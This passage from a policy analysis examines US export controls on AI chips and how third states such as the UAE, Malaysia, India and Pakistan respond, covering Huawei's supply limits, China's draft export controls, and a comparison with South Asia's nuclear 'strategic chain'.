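Bargaining did more than any other response to change how an individual state was treated. The UAE is the only country covered here that obtained a higher status and named exemptions for itself while its neighbours' status stayed the same. But it had money and a company that could cut its Chinese ties when told to, and it eventually took part in a war. Singapore has begun a more modest negotiation, and the arrangements that Teo and Kessler discussed will show whether a state gets anything in return for giving inspectors access.

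Protest had no visible effect of its own, since the governments that kept quiet got the same result. The change of administration in Washington probably mattered more than all the foreign objections. The diffusion rule gave sellers 120 days to prepare, and President Trump took office on the seventh day. If the rule had taken effect under a president who supported it, the Commission would have found it much harder to win its case.

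Malaysia introduced a permit and promised to follow US export controls but still ended up under a licence requirement, while India introduced no comparable permit and escaped one. The two cases are not a fair test of whether alignment works, because Malaysia acted in response to existing US suspicion. Without the permit, the US might have imposed limits in 2025 or set harsher terms in 2026. BIS did not issue the rule it had drafted in July 2025, which could mean that the permit delayed restrictions on Malaysia by more than a year. But the same draft covered Thailand, which got the same delay apparently without a similar permit, so the delay probably had more to do with Washington than with Malaysia's permit.

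US domestic politics also explains much of the timing of the administration's rule, announced on 16 November 2026. On 12 November, Prokerala reported, the Republican chairmen of three House committees demanded that Congress add four chip control bills, including one on remote access, to the annual defence policy bill. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over the scandal at the company. John Moolenaar, one of the three chairmen, welcomed the administration's rule.

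Politics explains the choice of countries less well. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all had companies in the Megaspeed network, and Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia on a large scale, so a purely technical review might have listed at least Malaysia and Singapore too. Those governments' actions since early 2025 seem to have done little to offset that. They can still try to change the terms while BIS accepts comments on the rule.

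## Do the limits push countries towards Chinese chips or their own?

Nvidia and Oracle both warned that limits on third states would weaken American companies, and Oracle expected Chinese competitors to take over the markets those companies lost. This is part of the substitution argument, which holds that states afraid of losing access to US chips will buy from another supplier or build their own. The argument applies even if Washington has not yet refused a buyer anything, as long as the buyer thinks a refusal is likely enough, and would be damaging enough, to justify paying more for an alternative.

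For a single buyer the argument comes down to an inequality. Switching pays if

p × L > C + q × L

where p is the chance that the United States cuts the buyer off during the life of the equipment, L is the loss if any supplier does so, C is the extra cost of the alternative (slower chips, more electricity, rewritten software), and q is the chance that the alternative supplier cuts the buyer off too. Suppose a cut-off would cost an operator $150 million, and Chinese equipment that does the same work costs $30 million more. If the Chinese supplier is perfectly reliable, switching pays once the chance of a US cut-off exceeds 20 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that China also stops supplying, the figure rises to 30 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why US limits alone cannot settle the matter. They raise p, while C depends mostly on Huawei and q on Beijing.

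### A slow drift

CSIS conceded in early 2025 that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, because it was one or two generations behind in chip performance and manufacturing. It also doubted the usual assumption that middle-tier countries would either earn promotion to the favoured group or align with China. It expected most to try for promotion, but thought some might join forces to build a "functional, mid-tier AI stack", meaning chips, data centres and models that were good enough for most purposes without matching the best American ones. Western governments had spent years reducing their dependence on China, and CSIS expected middle-tier countries to apply the same reasoning to the United States. It worried more about a gradual drift away from US control than about open rebellion.

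Open models were part of this prediction. The diffusion rule exempted published weights, so a developer could avoid its control on models by publishing them. CSIS thought this would encourage open development in the middle tier and leave China, the largest contributor of open models, leading that development.

That incentive applied only to very large models, and it disappeared in November 2026 when BIS deleted the control on weights. Chinese models have spread abroad regardless. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits their lower prices and improving capabilities since DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released its R1 model in early 2025. An Indian company can switch from an American model to a DeepSeek one and still run it on Nvidia chips. The popularity of Chinese models therefore fits the drift that CSIS described, but it is poor evidence that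 chip limits drive buyers away from US chips.

### Why 2025 and 2026 are a weak test

The diffusion rule never stopped a sale, so at most it can show how countries reacted to a limit they expected. They expected it for only four months, far less time than it takes to plan and equip a large data centre. The November 2026 rule is less than three weeks old.

Countries also had other reasons to want their own chips. India faced 50 per cent US tariffs in August 2025, and many governments were asking how far they wanted to depend on foreign AI. The diffusion rule may therefore have been the only reason for a national chip project announced that year, one of several reasons, or not a factor.

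It is also hard to tell why a buyer has not switched. It may stay with Nvidia because it trusts Washington, because Huawei has nothing to sell it, or because it fears US penalties for using Chinese chips. Only the first reason would count against the argument that the limits push countries towards Chinese chips, since the other two would mean only that the alternative was unavailable, which could change.

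The October 2023 licence requirement is a better test, because BIS enforced it against the Gulf states for years. In the UAE, at least, it had the opposite effect from the one the argument predicts. G42 got rid of its Huawei equipment and its Chinese investments while it waited for American licences. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) likewise lists the removal of Huawei equipment among the conditions that the UAE accepted. This does not refute the argument in general, because Washington was offering a large supply of better chips in return, and a buyer facing a flat refusal would not have that reason to bargain.

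### How much can Huawei supply?

Most of the evidence suggests Huawei cannot meet demand at home, let alone abroad. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would go to Chinese companies. Output has probably grown since, but it is unclear by how much. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026), which summarises a Fox News article, puts Huawei's expected chip revenue for 2026 at about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of chips because prices change. Huawei recently cited a shortage of components when it raised the price of one leading model, the Ascend 950DT, by 60 per cent, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

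One customer can absorb much of this supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, equal to four-fifths of the most that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. Huawei also faces less and less competition at home because Nvidia's sales in China have stalled, as ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June. China is the clearest case of a country replacing US chips with its own, but it is the target of the controls and has had far less choice than India or Malaysia.

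The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. According to specifications Huawei published in September 2025, the 950DT peaks at about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is half the TPP of an H100 and less than a quarter of a B200's. By this measure, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would equal about 81,000 H100s. The next model, the Ascend 960, should double the 950DT's TPP and roughly match the H100, but it goes on sale in 2027, five years after the H100 came out.

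Huawei is trying to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. The Straits Times describes a design that will soon link as many as 100,000 in one cluster through fast connections. Such a cluster needs electricity and space, which Malaysia and the Gulf may be able to spare, but Huawei doesn't have enough chips to spare for it. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware and use domestic chips mainly to run the finished models. A third state that wanted only to run models would therefore lose less by switching to Chinese chips than one that wanted to train them.

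### Huawei's projects abroad

| Date | Place | What Huawei or its partners proposed | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend units by 2026 | Deputy minister withdrew the announcement within a day |
| July 2025 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand | Small sales of an older chip, the Ascend 910B | No completed deal reported at the time |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Possible deployment of Ascend chips | Under consideration |
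| September 2026 | Malaysia, Egypt | Huawei exploring both markets | No deployment reported |

The Malaysian case of May 2025 was the most public. A deputy communications minister announced that Malaysia would be the first country outside China to deploy Huawei Ascend servers on a national scale. Her office retracted the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry said it was not a government project. The diffusion rule is very unlikely to have caused the announcement, since the Commerce Department had abandoned it six days earlier. The retraction fits better with fear of Washington, which had issued guidance on Huawei chips the same day the rule was abandoned.

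That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about selling them AI chips, in quantities in the low thousands. The president of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America described the company's interest in that region in an interview in Rio de Janeiro (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). All of this is evidence that Huawei wants foreign customers, and Beijing supports it. None of it shows a third state replacing Nvidia. There is no public count of Ascend chips in use outside China, so there may be small unreported installations.

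US guidance probably explains some of the caution. O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) advised companies to check whether they used the Ascend models that BIS had named and to get US authorisation before continuing. The legal basis is a general prohibition on dealing in goods that a party knows are connected with an export violation. Fudan University points out that this can apply to service providers as well as the chips' users. Engineering firms and banks with American business to lose might therefore be unwilling to work with a Malaysian data centre that bought Ascend servers.

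Washington has also begun to compete for the same customers. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of US companies to propose complete packages of chips, storage, models, security and applications for sale abroad. Some groups will offer a standard package, while others will form for a particular deal. According to Fudan University, this could make buying American simpler, because a foreign government would choose one approved package instead of negotiating with many suppliers. In the inequality, the programme raises C, the relative cost of going elsewhere, while chip limits raise p, so the two policies have opposing effects.

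The Fudan paper also argues that a withdrawn US draft rule from early 2026 would have turned data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia into something like a US "enclave" on foreign soil, because it demanded inspections and customer data. A Chinese university has an obvious interest in making that argument, but a government could resent such inspections even if its chips always arrived on time.

### China restricts exports too

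China's commerce ministry published draft controls on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). They cover large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The comment period closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register before they sell listed technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of it to a foreign owner.

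In answers to reporters, 商务部 (2026) said that the draft does not cover products made with the listed technologies, so Huawei could still ship finished Ascend processors to Egypt. The draft does restrict technology for designing AI chips that combine several pieces of silicon in one package, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis in a Chinese magazine, finds the thresholds low enough to stop Huawei and other leading chip designers from freely transferring their designs.

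According to the same analysis, a Chinese company would probably need a licence to export a complete computing centre of 10,000 or more AI chips to the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to hand over the source code of the software that runs it. But the ministry promised nearly automatic licences for centres that Chinese companies build and operate abroad. A state could therefore get a large Chinese-run centre more easily than one it could run alone, which is a drawback for a government that avoided Nvidia to depend less on foreigners.

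The draft treats models similarly. Access over the internet would stay unrestricted, as would anything already published. But the draft would restrict the transfer of a closed model if its training took at least 10^26 operations (the threshold the diffusion rule used for American model weights), if it has at least two trillion parameters (another name for weights), or if it is among the world's ten most capable models. 荣 gives ERNIE 5.0, a closed Chinese model, as an example that exceeds the size limit and does not qualify for the exemption. The published version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro is exempt.

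Chinese models may not stay open either. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and another developer whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A state that adopts Chinese open models can keep the copies it has, but it cannot be sure of getting the next version.

The case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company, probably helped shape the draft. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by the US company Meta. Beijing ordered the parties to cancel the sale in April 2026. Chinese officials were worried about technology leaving through Singapore, while American officials were worried about chips reaching China through it.

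The draft is milder than the US controls. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that members of a Chinese-backed AI cooperation organisation will get extra help. The draft does not prove that China would cut off a customer, but it means q in the inequality is no longer zero, and a cautious buyer would have to take it into account.

### India's own GPU

A country that builds its own chips can in principle avoid both American and Chinese suppliers. On 9 November 2026 S. Krishnan of India's electronics ministry set a target of roughly 24 months for an Indian GPU, which means late 2028. IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026) presents the plan as part of an effort to rely less on foreign chipmakers. India needed no US licence when Krishnan spoke, and the diffusion rule had ended eighteen months earlier.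 The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had already talked in early 2025 about building an Indian GPU within three to five years. This was soon after BIS issued the rule, but also soon after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much a country outside the United States could do.

The money for the GPU will come from the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, for which the government approved 1.275 trillion rupees (roughly $14 billion) in July 2026, as IANS's *India building domestic capabilities from chip design to indigenous AI models* (2026) reported. That sum covers the whole chip industry, including plants, materials and design firms. The government has not published a budget for the GPU itself, so outsiders cannot judge whether the project has enough money.

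Progress so far is real but a long way from an H100:

- By April 2026, 75 institutions had sent 211 chip designs for manufacture. Indian teams have had seven chips made, some on a 12-nanometre process. Nvidia used a process of that class for its V100 in 2017, whose TPP of about 2,000 is an eighth of an H100's.
- Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi have designed a working "micro-GPU", which Rediff's *IIT Delhi Breakthrough* (2026) calls the first of its kind in India. Its possible uses include small embedded devices.
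- Start-ups are working on AI chips for cameras and cars, according to CNA's *India was late to the AI chip race* (2026).
- Several Indian companies make servers, and the state-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) has designed its own server platform, Rudra.

Neither camera chips nor server processors would help an operator in Mumbai that had lost access to Nvidia's chips, although camera chips may be a good business and servers still need processors.

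Manufacturing is harder than design. The large plant that Tata is building in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner is meant for 28-nanometre and older processes, several generations behind what a modern AI chip needs. India would probably need TSMC or another foreign manufacturer to make a competitive GPU, and these manufacturers use US equipment. If the chip were powerful enough, the foreign direct product rule would cover it, even if an Indian company had designed it for Indian customers. The chip would not need a licence for India today, and it would reduce India's dependence on Nvidia, but a future US administration could require a licence for it, just as it could for an H100.

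### The Cray that India did and did not get

Indians who favour self-reliance often cite a case from the mid-1980s, when Rajiv Gandhi's government asked to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors, to forecast the monsoon. US officials worried that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, or that Soviet engineers would get access to it. As the story is usually told, the US refused, so India built its own supercomputer.

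Washington refused that model, but in 1987 the Reagan administration approved a slower, single-processor one, the X-MP/14, subject to safeguards on its use. India's new weather forecasting centre in New Delhi had it by 1989. India also wanted a machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore but did not get it.

The Indian government set up C-DAC in 1988 and gave it three years to build a computer with a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion arithmetic operations a second. Accounts put the budget at 300 million or 375 million rupees, about $21 million to $27 million at the time. C-DAC completed the computer, PARAM 8000, in 1991, and its theoretical peak met the target with 256 processors. C-DAC later exported a few.

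PARAM's peak speed was a little more than twice that of the two-processor Cray X-MP that India had requested. Each X-MP processor could do a little over 0.2 gigaflops, so the Cray managed between 0.4 and 0.5. The popular claim that PARAM was 28 times as powerful therefore cannot be right for peak speed. Even the peak figures overstate PARAM's advantage, because a weather program could use much of the speed of the Cray's two fast processors but lost time on PARAM while hundreds of small processors passed data to each other.

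PARAM's processors were also imported. They were transputers, chips designed for parallel computing by the British company Inmos. Replacing an American machine with an Indian design was a considerable feat of engineering, but C-DAC still depended on foreign suppliers.

The refusal was not the only cause, either. India's National Aerospace Laboratories was running a parallel computer, Flosolver, in 1986, before the Cray dispute was settled. Engineers in several countries were building cheap supercomputers from many small processors at the time. The refusal probably explains why C-DAC got its money and its deadline. Without it, India might have built something similar a few years later and with less urgency.

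### The tiers of 1996

The US applied a tier system to India long before the diffusion rule. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups for exports of high-performance computers, with performance measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

| Tier | Examples | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None for ordinary sales |
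| 2 | South Korea, Singapore, Brazil, Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | India, Pakistan, China, Russia, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Near-total embargo |

India and China were both in Tier 3. The tiers limited the power of each computer but set no country quotas, so an Indian university could buy any number of machines below the threshold.

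C-DAC took advantage of this with PARAM 10000, which it unveiled in 1998. The machine linked workstations that used processors from the US company Sun, none of which was a supercomputer on its own. Its designers said it could be expanded to 100 gigaflops. Ordinary computers also kept getting faster, so Washington had to keep raising the limits. By early 2002 the Tier 3 threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian threshold of 1996.

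Later history does not support the claim that denial made India self-reliant in computing. C-DAC's PARAM Siddhi-AI of 2020 runs on Nvidia chips, and in 2018 the weather centre and its sister institute in Pune each installed a new Cray supercomputer. India did gain an agency that could design large systems, and C-DAC's Rudra servers come from that work. India also never chose between importing computers and building its own. It installed the Cray it was offered while building PARAM, much as it now buys Nvidia's B300s while planning its own GPU.

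India would find it harder to repeat PARAM under strict chip controls. C-DAC succeeded because it could buy the components even when it could not buy a finished supercomputer. Today's rules apply to the chips themselves, including some small chips that a buyer could combine. If Washington strictly limited India's access to chips, Indian engineers could still connect thousands of processors, but they would first have to find someone willing to sell or make them.

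## Do export controls spread along chains as arsenals do?

US chip controls started with China and went on to affect India, Pakistan and the Gulf, mostly without the chain of reactions that nuclear strategists describe. In that chain, US forces worry China, Chinese forces worry India and Indian forces worry Pakistan, so an American decision about missile defence could eventually change what Pakistan builds. With chips, Washington can limit any of these countries directly, without waiting for one to react to another. But smuggling and China's own export controls do produce something like a chain.

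### The strategic chain

The strategic chain is the idea that the arsenals of Pakistan, India, China and the United States are linked because each state arms against the next. According to Einhorn and Sidhu (2017) in *The Strategic Chain*, Pakistan responds to India, India to both Pakistan and China, and China to both India and the United States. The paper reports on a Brookings Institution project that brought together former officials and scholars from the four countries in 2016.

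The first link depends on whether China's weapons would survive an attack. China has kept a fairly small nuclear force and promises to use it only in retaliation, so the force deters an enemy only if enough of it would survive a first strike. Zhao Tong, who wrote the project's paper on China, says Beijing worries most about two American technologies, missile defence and conventional prompt global strike (fast long-range weapons with non-nuclear warheads). The strike weapons might destroy many Chinese missiles on the ground, and interceptors might then stop some of the rest. China has been deploying missiles that move by road, missiles with several warheads each, and submarines.

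The second link runs from China to India. In his paper on India, Rajesh Rajagopalan noted that the country did not yet have missiles that could reach all of China from southern India, and he expected it to keep developing its forces for at least two more decades.

Pakistan cannot assume that India would use those missiles only against China. In the Pakistani paper, Syed Muhammad Ali argues that India's most advanced missiles would be more effective against Pakistan.

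Einhorn and Sidhu conclude that restraint is hard to start in the middle of the chain. India will not readily accept limits agreed with Pakistan that would also weaken it against China, and China may resist limits while the United States keeps developing the weapons that worry it.

### Other reasons for the buildups

The chain is only part of the explanation. Einhorn and Sidhu also mention old conflicts, mistrust, resentment of foreign interference and domestic pressures. Zhao writes that China sometimes develops a nuclear technology simply to master it, because its leaders believe that a country with its history of foreign invasion must not fall behind. That motive would remain even if the United States built nothing new.

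States also sometimes choose not to react. When Pakistan introduced short-range nuclear weapons for battlefield use, India did not build its own. Rajagopalan attributes this partly to India's view that nuclear weapons are only for retaliation.

It is not even clear whether Pakistan reacted to India or India to Pakistan. Ali, a Pakistani, traces his country's nuclear deterrent to India's 1974 test, while Rajagopalan, an Indian, writes that Pakistan's nuclear work in the 1980s forced a reluctant India to build weapons.

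The four-country chain also leaves out Russia, which Einhorn and Sidhu excluded to keep the project manageable, although Matthew Kroenig's paper on the United States called Russia the most troublesome of the new threats to US security. Other relationships cut across the chain, such as China's long cooperation with Pakistan. South Asian Voices' *The China-India-Pakistan Triangle* argues that looking at any two of these countries alone gives an incomplete picture. That is a good reason to study the links, but it does not show how strong they are. The project's participants made an informed judgement, without measuring the effect, that US developments "could" cause reactions down the chain.

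### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States adds 100 units of military strength and each state down the chain responds by adding a fixed share of what the state before it added.

| State | What it faces | Share it answers with | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | 100 |
| China | 100 from the United States | 0.5 | 50 |
| India | 50 from China | 0.4 | 20 |
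| Pakistan | 20 from India | 0.5 | 10 |

Pakistan's addition is the product of the first amount and all three shares:

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10

If India does not react, its share is zero, which makes the product zero. Pakistan then adds nothing, however strongly it would have reacted to India.

This simple version leaves out the reactions that run back up the chain. Suppose India also adds 0.2 units for each unit that Pakistan adds, and China adds 0.1 for each Indian unit. The three amounts then depend on one another:

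- China = 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × India
- India = 0.4 × China + 0.2 × Pakistan
- Pakistan = 0.5 × India

The arsenals settle at about 52 units for China, 23 for India and 12 for Pakistan, slightly more than before. If India added about 1.9 units or more for each Pakistani one, the two countries' reactions would reinforce each other and the buildup would never settle. India has not matched Pakistan's battlefield weapons, which suggests that its real response is much smaller, at least for that kind of weapon.

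A chip control takes effect without any of these reactions. Under the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set Pakistan's allocation at 50,000 H100-equivalents. That allocation would have been the same if India had bought no chips, ignored the rule or doubled its own allocation through an agreement with Washington.

The rule would also have tightened access for India on the same day as it eased small orders for Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In the arms example, by contrast, an American increase can never reduce the other three states' arsenals, because every share is positive or zero.

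### Power at the hub

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) offers a better model for this kind of power. It describes the world economy as networks in which companies and institutions are the nodes and their dealings are the ties. A few nodes, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest. Hubs tend to keep growing because newcomers connect to whatever most others already use.

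A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government with authority over the hub also needs agencies and laws that let it use that authority. Washington and its allies could monitor SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers, and could exclude banks from it. The United States could also collect huge amounts of information from the internet, but it had no comparable means of making its internet companies cut other countries off.

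Advanced chips meet both conditions. Nvidia and TSMC are the hubs, the foreign direct product rule extends US authority over their products, and BIS can require licences. Farrell and Newman wrote three years before the controls began and discussed supply chains only briefly, so applying their argument to AI chips is an inference. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) connects their argument to China's dependence on imported semiconductor technology. But it also draws on the example of CoCom, the Western body that coordinated export controls during the Cold War, to question whether the controls are as potent as their advocates claim.

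A hub can quickly affect several countries. In November 2026, Dell and Supermicro froze server orders for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia on Nvidia's instructions while companies worked out the new licensing rules, according to The News International's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The freeze reached all four countries without any of them having to react to another. The News International also reports that Malaysia asked Washington to name the importers of Nvidia chips. The request illustrates the other kind of power, because Malaysia was assuming that the US government knew more than Malaysian officials about chips on Malaysian soil.

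Hub power has limits. Farrell and Newman point out that the oil market has too many suppliers for any one government to control it in this way. They also expect states to leave a network once the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits. Huawei could therefore weaken US control by selling enough good chips abroad, but it does not yet have enough of them.

### Freeing India without freeing Pakistan

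India and Pakistan are a useful case because the United States once restricted exports to both. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month. Washington imposed restrictions on each country directly, so the restrictions did not spread along the chain as the tests had. It lifted many of them from both countries in 2001.

In September 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security still listed India and Pakistan each under three of its headings for countries of concern. The bureau removed India from those headings in January 2011 under an agreement that President Obama and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had made in November 2010, according to *Revisions to U.S. Export and Reexport Controls*. Pakistan's position did not change, so India's improvement did not make it worse.

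The UAE's promotion in July 2026 followed the same pattern. The Federal Register rule changed the UAE's entries in the country chart but not Pakistan's. Pakistan is still under all three headings in the Bureau of Industry and Security's current chart.

Washington can still link two countries, as it did in 1998 and 2001. A future administration might refuse Pakistan more chips until India accepts some condition. But that would be an American policy, which Washington could drop without either country changing its behaviour.

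### Five tests of the analogy

The table compares the two processes. The comparison is an inference from the works above, since *The Strategic Chain* and *Weaponised interdependence* both predate the AI chip controls.

| Test | Nuclear arsenals in the chain | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Path | From each state to the next | From Washington to each state directly |
| Motive | Fear of a rival's weapons | US concern about China, and a wish for influence over buyers |
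| Direction | Each reacting state gains capability | Buyers first lose access to capability |
| Distance | The effect shrinks if each state answers with only part of what it faces | The effect depends on the rule's categories |
| Reversal | One state's restraint may not persuade the next | Washington can free one country and not another |

The motives overlap somewhat, because buyers can also act out of fear. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear becoming targets to isolate themselves from a network or try to reshape it. CSIS made a similar prediction about the diffusion rule. It noted that US controls had grown by most of a thousand pages in 30 months, and that countries that had accepted controls on China could now see that Washington might use the same tools on them. But these countries fear their supplier, whereas a Pakistani general worried about Indian missiles fears a rival and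 so has a reason to match whatever it builds.

Over a longer period, a control may also increase the restricted country's capability. India built its PARAM supercomputer after the United States refused it a Cray, and it now plans its own GPU. This narrows the difference in direction between controls and arsenals, although a buyer that builds a substitute is replacing something it could not get rather than matching a neighbour.

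The case of Nscale shows how little distance matters. The London company rents ByteDance Nvidia chips in data centres in Norway and Iceland. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Nscale must now apply for a US licence to continue. ByteDance deals with Nscale through a Singapore unit and once accounted for 73 per cent of its revenue. Norway was among the 18 allies that the diffusion rule favoured, yet an operator there faces the same limit on Chinese customers as one in India or Malaysia.

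Undoing the first step in a chain may not undo the later ones. Participants in the Brookings project suggested only that American and Chinese restraint "might be a necessary precondition" for some kinds of restraint by India and Pakistan. In the worked example, Pakistan could keep its ten units even if the United States gave up its 100. BIS can remove a licence requirement in a day, but lenders may stay wary of a country that was once on a list, and sellers may go on refusing customers they are legally allowed to supply.

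### When smuggling moves, limits follow

Diversion comes closest to a chain effect. A smuggler who can no longer ship through one country has a reason to try another, and BIS may then restrict that country too.

The arithmetic can look much like that of the arms chain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that smugglers send 100 chips to China through one country. A new licence requirement there stops 80 of them, and the smugglers reroute half of those, or 40, through a second country. If the same happens in the second country and then in a third, the rerouted flow shrinks from 40 to 16 and then to about 6. About 38 of the original 100 chips still reach China, and three countries now have a licence requirement.

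The history partly fits this pattern. In 2022 BIS required licences for AI chip exports to China. In 2023 it extended the requirement to several dozen other countries, but not to Malaysia or Singapore, where it later found much of its evidence of diversion. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to both, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

The first step is well supported, because smugglers would have little reason to send chips to China through Malaysia if they could ship them there directly. The later steps are less certain. BIS chose the countries it added in 2023 from existing security lists rather than by tracing smuggling routes, and Malaysia also attracted legitimate data centre companies. Nobody has shown that smugglers turned to Malaysia because BIS had restricted the Gulf. Testing this would require knowing when particular smugglers changed their routes. Court cases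 may eventually provide some of that evidence.

Each new limit still requires a decision in Washington. BIS can also break the pattern with a rule that applies everywhere, leaving no unrestricted country to move to. The diffusion rule would have done this by requiring licences worldwide. The requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies, which BIS confirmed in May 2026, does so more narrowly. A state in an arms chain has no comparable way to stop all the later reactions at once.

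### Do controls lead to more controls?

Some writers describe export controls as weapons. CNAS's *This Secret Deal Cemented U.S. Economic Power. Donald Trump Could Squander It* (2025) says the United States has the world's most fearsome "economic arsenal" and notes that China and the European Union, among others, are starting to catch up. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later essay by Farrell and Newman, argues that the United States is learning what it is like when others use such methods against it.

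China's draft controls on AI technology support this view, and they share the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations for closed models. The draft can easily be read as a response to years of US controls, though the shared threshold doesn't prove imitation, because that number was already a familiar marker for very large models. Einhorn and Sidhu expected China to respond similarly to American weapons, by either countering or imitating them.

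The resemblance weakens after that first step. China's draft would apply to buyers in many countries, so China would become a second hub and India would face restrictions from two suppliers. For the chain to continue, India would have to answer China's controls with its own, and Pakistan would have to answer India's. There is no sign of either so far. Malaysia introduced a permit for exports of US chips, but it was responding to US suspicion, not countering a rival.

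Attempts at self-reliance are a more promising candidate for a chain. According to Farrell and Newman, Beijing seems to have reconsidered its dependence on foreign chipmakers because the US decided to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Years later, soon after China's DeepSeek released its R1 model, an Indian minister spoke of building an Indian GPU. One could therefore argue that American controls led China to seek self-reliance, which in turn led India to seek it too.

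DeepSeek is the weak point in the case for a chain, because it has trained its leading models largely on Nvidia hardware, so R1 was not clearly a product of Chinese independence from US chips. India's minister also spoke within weeks of the diffusion rule, which gave India a direct reason to want its own GPU. A direct reaction to Washington explains the evidence at least as well as a chain does.

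### Pakistan's chips

There is little public information about Pakistan's AI chips, and it does not show Pakistan trying to get more of them because India has them, as it would if access to chips worked like nuclear weapons.

The clearest figure comes from Data Vault, a Pakistani data centre company that has launched an AI cloud service with the telecoms company Telenor. Dawn's *Pakistan's AI potential being unlocked with local data centre* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Mehwish Salman Ali, as saying it had obtained more than 3,000 GPUs and was the only data centre in the country offering GPU services. If all were H100s, they would equal about 6 per cent of the allocation the diffusion rule would have given Pakistan. The IndiaAI Mission may have 15 times as many GPUs as Data Vault.

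Ali told Dawn that Pakistan was on a restricted list, that nobody there could normally buy such chips legally, and that Data Vault had "official and special" approval from Nvidia. The rules are less strict than this suggests. Pakistani buyers need a licence for chips like the H100, but BIS ordinarily presumes approval. Nvidia's approval cannot replace a US licence. Dawn mentions strict checks on the company's technology, compliance and finances, but does not name the GPU model or say whether BIS had licensed the sale.

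The stated purposes are domestic. Data Vault and Telenor want Pakistani companies and universities to develop models for Urdu and regional languages, and to process medical, financial and government data without sending it abroad. Dawn's report does not mention India.

So there is no evidence here that Pakistan's chip policy is a response to India's. This is a weak finding, because companies rarely mention military rivalry when they launch a cloud service, and the Pakistani government may have motives that do not appear in a report about one data centre. Better evidence would be a Pakistani budget request that cited India's GPU numbers, or a Pakistani purchase that officials justified by pointing to an Indian one.

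Pakistani operators have a more immediate reason to follow US export policy. Imran and Siddiqui (2026) warned on 11 November, in *Jensen Huang Spy Scandal Puts Pakistan's Nvidia Chip Pipeline Under Scrutiny*, that tighter US rules after the Megaspeed affair could hurt data centres in Karachi that had bought their chips lawfully. BIS issued its rule five days later. Pakistan, which already needed licences, was not among the five countries newly listed. India had no part in the risk to the Karachi data centres, which came from a Singapore company and a US decision.

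### How far does the analogy hold?

A defender of the analogy can argue that the result matters more than the exact path. In both cases, a US decision about China has effects on India and Pakistan that few people planned. Smugglers change routes, China writes its own controls, and governments start to worry about depending on foreigners.

Regional rivalries also influence Washington's choices. South Asian Voices noted the view that Chinese pressure on the Indian border was likely to push New Delhi closer to the United States, and Washington has reason to share technology more freely with a country it values as a counterweight to China. A Chinese move against India could therefore make it easier for India to get chips, a chain of reactions that would loosen a control instead of spreading one.

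The case against the analogy is that its predictions are wrong. From November 2023 to January 2025, Pakistan needed a licence for H100s and India did not. If the controls had reached Pakistan through India, Pakistan would not have needed one either. In January 2026 BIS made it easier for China to get approval for some advanced chips, and ten months later it required licences for five countries that were not the target. If controls spread outwards from China along a chain, the easier terms would have spread too.

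One objection to the strategic chain is that domestic politics and national pride explain much of the nuclear buildup. If so, the chain is a weaker guide to arsenals than it appears, but the comparison with chip export controls still fails.

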